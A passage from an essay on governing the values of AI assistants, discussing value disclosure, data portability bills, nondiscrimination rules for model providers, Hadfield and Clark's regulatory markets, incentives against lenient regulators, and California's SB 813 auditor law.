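Requiring companies to disclose their assistants' values would help users who can't tell what those values are, and would make secret edits like those to Grok's instructions harder. Disclosure is now mostly voluntary, as it is when Anthropic and OpenAI publish their standards. A California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but the framework doesn't show whether an assistant puts candour above kindness.

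A duty to publish rules out almost no assistant, though a religious order that reserves some teachings for initiates might object. The hard part is deciding what to publish. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that the market can reward trustworthiness once people can see and compare it, and proposes tiered certificates. But someone has to decide what earns a higher tier, and Trump and his critics would disagree about which answers on systemic racism show bias. Publishing each assistant's actual answers to the same fifty hard questions, including the physician's, would avoid most of that dispute, though someone would still have to pick the questions.

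Stored memories tie users to a provider, and the right to take one's history elsewhere would weaken that tie. Maria's company could move its assistant 15 points from her ideal before she left, and 5 of those points came from the trouble of switching. If easy transfer of her history cut those 5 points to 1, the company could move the assistant only 11 points.

Companies have started to offer transfers themselves. In March 2026 Anthropic and Google released tools for importing memories or chats from rival assistants, according to The Machine Herald's *Google and Anthropic Launch Competing Import Tools as AI Chatbot Data Portability* (2026), an AI-written summary of press reports. Companies have a commercial reason to build import tools, which bring in customers. They have much less reason to help customers take their data out, so a legal duty would matter most for exports.

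American legislators have drafted such duties. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to data privacy, portability, and interoperability* (2026), a February bill, covers a user's prompts, conversations, files and preferences but excludes the company's trade secrets. A company might therefore hand over everything a user typed but keep the profile it built from that data. A bill drafted for the U.S. Congress (2026) in July would require chatbot providers to store any logs they keep in a portable format that users can download. It would also forbid them from charging more or giving worse service to people who won't let them train on those logs.

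Portability passes the test easily. The congressional draft covers only logs that a provider retains, so someone who wants an assistant that forgets everything could still have one. However, other people have an interest in those logs. For example, a woman's conversations about her divorce are also about her husband.

Bader offers another reason to count portability among the framework's own tasks. He argues that if the framework should stop communities from holding members by force, it seems it should also help people who are kept in place by the cost of moving, and that a state larger than the minimal one might do this better. Whether a larger state would do better depends on how many people are stuck, how much better off they would be elsewhere and how much it would cost to help them leave. Exporting a file costs much less than moving a family, so the case for government help is stronger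 for AI than for Nozick's villages.

### Keeping alternatives available

Portability does little for users who have no better provider to switch to. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google control models that thousands of smaller companies need. Application developers paid more than $37 billion for access in 2025, three times as much as the year before. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the coding tool. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be "odd" to keep selling to a company that was joining a rival.

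Ramzanali and Wheeler want a rule like those that once governed railways and telephone companies. A model provider could not discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality, or cut off a customer for competing with it. The rule would protect a small religious assistant from a supplier that wanted to take its customers, but would not clearly protect it from one that disliked its religion. A broader rule could also forbid discrimination over customers' values. A lab might then have to supply an assistant that praises Hitler, unless somebody decided which values justify a refusal. Kukathas might add that such a rule could force a lab's founders to act against their consciences.

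In the United States this rule is only a proposal. The European Union has the Digital Markets Act, which stops the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, from favouring their own services or tying products together. According to Ramzanali and Wheeler, the European Commission decided not to extend the act to generative AI. According to *Regulating artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Hausfeld, the act can still apply when a gatekeeper builds AI into one of its designated services, or when an AI company becomes a gatekeeper itself. An assistant inside a dominant phone system is therefore more likely to fall under the act than a separate chatbot.

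Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission has named AI and cloud computing as enforcement priorities. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*, the Commission is also examining whether chatbot providers should get access to data that Google has to share. These measures limit what a dominant company may do to its rivals, but they don't stop anyone from choosing a particular kind of assistant.

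Subsidies address the egalitarian complaint that some groups are too poor to attract a provider. Vouchers for AI would let users choose the values, but the government would have to decide which providers could accept them, and atheist taxpayers might have to help pay for Magisterium AI, a Catholic chatbot.

A government could build an assistant instead, but then it would have to decide what the assistant tells the physician who gave the wrong dose. A public model that people can adapt would let them make more of that choice themselves. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released one, Apertus, in 2025. Either way, the state must tax people for something beyond protection, which Nozick's theory of rights forbids. His argument about utopia doesn't rely on that theory, so it leaves more open whether the state may levy such a tax.

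The remaining remedy is to give users a say when a provider wants to change its assistant, which republicans and democrats both want. A law requiring every provider to hold a vote would fail the test, because some Catholics want an assistant that answers to bishops and not to its subscribers. A duty to give notice and to let an outsider hear complaints is easier to defend, because bishops can give notice too and the outsider would hold a provider only to the standard it had published. Users have few such rights in 2026. Even the working groups that will advise California on checking AI systems must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but need not include anyone who represents users.

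### A market in regulators

These rules need enforcement, and governments have trouble keeping up with AI. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that legislatures face a technical deficit because they can't easily turn their aims into technical requirements. Leaving the job to industry creates a democratic deficit, because voters can't remove the people who then make choices about values. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies their system would regulate.

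They propose that governments set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. An outcome may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as no unjustified discrimination in hiring. Every company in the field must hire a licensed regulator, but it may choose which one and switch later. The regulator writes requirements, monitors the company and can collect fines. All regulators must achieve the government's outcomes to keep their licences, so they are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency.

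For example, a government might want high confidence that terrorists can't use an AI model to make biological weapons. It would appoint experts to judge which testers' methods gave that confidence, and developers would have to hire one of the approved testers. Rival testers would have a reason to invent better tests, which Hadfield and Clark think government engineers have little incentive to do.

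Countries with different goals could use the same private regulators. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven firms that check facial recognition for bias. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the finished system, and one uses panels of people, like juries. One country might license all seven, another might reject the panels, and a third might reject the firms that only inspect data. A company that wanted to sell in all three countries could hire one of the statistical testers instead of learning three sets of procedures, though each country could still set its own target for bias.

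This puts a market inside the framework. In Nozick's picture, communities compete under a central authority that enforces the common rules. Here, users choose among providers, and providers choose who enforces the rules on them. This resembles the competing protection agencies in Nozick's account of how a state could arise, but people hire those agencies to protect themselves, whereas an AI company hires the regulator that is supposed to protect other people from the company, and users have no say in which regulator it picks.

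A market in regulators also doesn't settle whose values count. Few people would object if a government set a required outcome on biological weapons. But if it required assistants to be "politically balanced", its own idea of balance would bind every provider, and the regulators would compete to enforce it cheaply.

China shows how precisely a state can turn official values into measurable outcomes. Hadfield and Clark describe a technical standard for implementing measures that include a duty to uphold "core socialist values". Developers must write at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Private regulators could check those figures as efficiently as any others.

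### The race to leniency

A company that can choose its regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one, so regulators that want its business have a reason to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark take this danger seriously, citing the credit rating agencies, which faced no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis and were protected from liability for their errors. They also cite Boeing, which had two 737 MAX aircraft crash after the US aviation regulator, with too little money to supervise the company, relied on it to certify much of its own work.

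Hadfield and Clark's remedy is for governments to measure results and take licences away from regulators that cheat. This may be easier than regulating companies directly, because an agency could watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and regulators would have a reason to report one another. But Hadfield and Clark admit that the system can't make up for a government that doesn't want to regulate. They also say that two or three companies are too few to support several competing regulators, which is a serious problem when so few companies build the leading models.

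How governments pay the regulators matters too. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) simulates 50 regulators and 50 AI companies that copy the most profitable strategies. Regulators can pay for thorough checks or do cheap ones that catch nothing. Each company sees how good its regulator is before deciding whether to take risks.

In a simplified version of the model, suppose thorough checks cost a regulator an extra $1 million per company. Under a flat fee, a careless regulator makes more profit because it keeps the money it saves. Paying a bounty for each violation doesn't fix this, because companies behave well when they face a thorough regulator, which then catches nobody and earns no bounties to cover the $1 million.

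Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", in which the government always pays unless it finds that a regulator missed something it should have caught. Let g be the payment, c the extra cost of thorough checks and q the chance that the government discovers a careless regulator's failure. A thorough regulator whose companies all behave earns g − c, and a careless one earns (1 − q)g on average. Thoroughness pays if

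qg > c

With a payment of $3 million, the government has to discover more than a third of failures, so it still needs inspectors who can find what private regulators miss. Bova and colleagues also warn that generous payments can slow companies down when the risks are low, but they find that a regulatory market balances safety against excessive regulation better than direct government regulation does when nobody knows how large the risks are. However, their model matches companies with regulators, so it leaves out the most direct route to leniency, which is companies shopping for lenient regulators.

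### What California enacted

California's Senate Bill 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, looks like a first attempt at such a market, but it has much less force. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how to designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

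| | Hadfield and Clark's proposal | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government sets | Outcomes that companies must achieve | Criteria for choosing auditors |
| Must AI companies hire one? | Yes | No |
| Power over the company | Can impose requirements and collect fines | Can audit, but not fine |
| If a system falls short | The regulator can penalise the company | No liability for that reason alone |
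| Check on the private body | It can lose its licence | It can lose its designation |

A court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may consider an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case. The law also requires the agency to state publicly that it does not endorse any AI system. The law differs greatly from the original bill, which would have protected developers from civil lawsuits if a private body had certified their AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, would have created a state commission with both minimum and advanced safety standards. The legislature dropped both proposals.

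The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls the law a voluntary framework and the first of its kind in the nation. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* notes that Connecticut had already created a pilot programme for similar organisations in June. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a companion bill that sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

SB 813 gives some protection against lenient audits, since an AI company may pay its auditor at market rates but the payment may not depend on the result. The company can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year, and auditors know this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that badly designed oversight bodies can come under the influence of the industry they check. It also argues that they should examine AI as organisations use it, not just leading models with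 catastrophic risks. An auditor with this wider task could look at the landlord's screening system as well as the model behind it.

SB 813 comes closest of these measures to the thin rules of premise 5, and it also does the least for users. It doesn't require anyone to publish an audit's findings. The auditors report annually to the agency and legislature on their own methods, funding and governance. Someone choosing between two assistants may therefore learn nothing from the audits or the reports.

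### Whether this is still a meta-utopia

On Bader's definition, even a large state could be a meta-utopia if everyone in it happened to belong to the association they thought best. Portability, ordinary competition law and a duty to give notice rule out hardly any assistants, and by making it easier to switch, they may help more people use the one they think best. People could still pursue Nozick's ideal through a market with these rules, even if he would object to how the state enforced them.

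Goldstein and Salib would probably call a fair market in AI values an ordinary regulated market and see no problem with that. They point out that all advanced liberal countries mix markets with democratic control, and treat rights of property, contract, speech and voting as ways to adjust the mix. They also expect AI to make it cheaper to check quality, detect fraud and monitor contracts, which could reduce the need for government. For example, a user's software might question ten assistants overnight and report how they differ, though the user would have to trust whoever made the software.

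A strict libertarian would answer that every added rule gives a majority another way to set values. Officials chosen by voters or their representatives have to decide which questions go into the disclosure test, which refusals are unjust and who may accept vouchers. Hadfield and Clark themselves expect that legislators may switch from setting outcomes to dictating details after a serious accident. Trump's order requires "ideological neutrality" but also names an ideology that federal buyers should keep out. SB 813 shows that rules can also shrink in the legislature, but it is only one bill.

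The critics reply that a market without these rules was never neutral. Hadfield and Clark call it an insight of regulatory theory that there is "no such thing as an unregulated market". Suppose a company refuses to give a woman her three years of conversations. If no law gives her a right to them, the company can keep them, and the courts will protect its computers if she tries to take the conversations herself. The law thus favours the company even though it contains no rule about portability. Similarly, if a legislature passes no rule about the physician's assistant, the patient has only the protection that existing negligence law provides.

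This defeats the claim that having fewer rules is neutral, but it doesn't make all rules equally partisan. A Catholic and an atheist can each keep the assistant they prefer whether the woman or the company controls her history, but not if the law tells every assistant what to say about God. The libertarian's warning is therefore most persuasive about rules that dictate what assistants say to their own users.

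Rules that protect outsiders, such as a tenant whom a landlord's AI system rejects, are harder to keep neutral. Portability and vouchers do not help her, so a legislature has to decide what the system may count against her.
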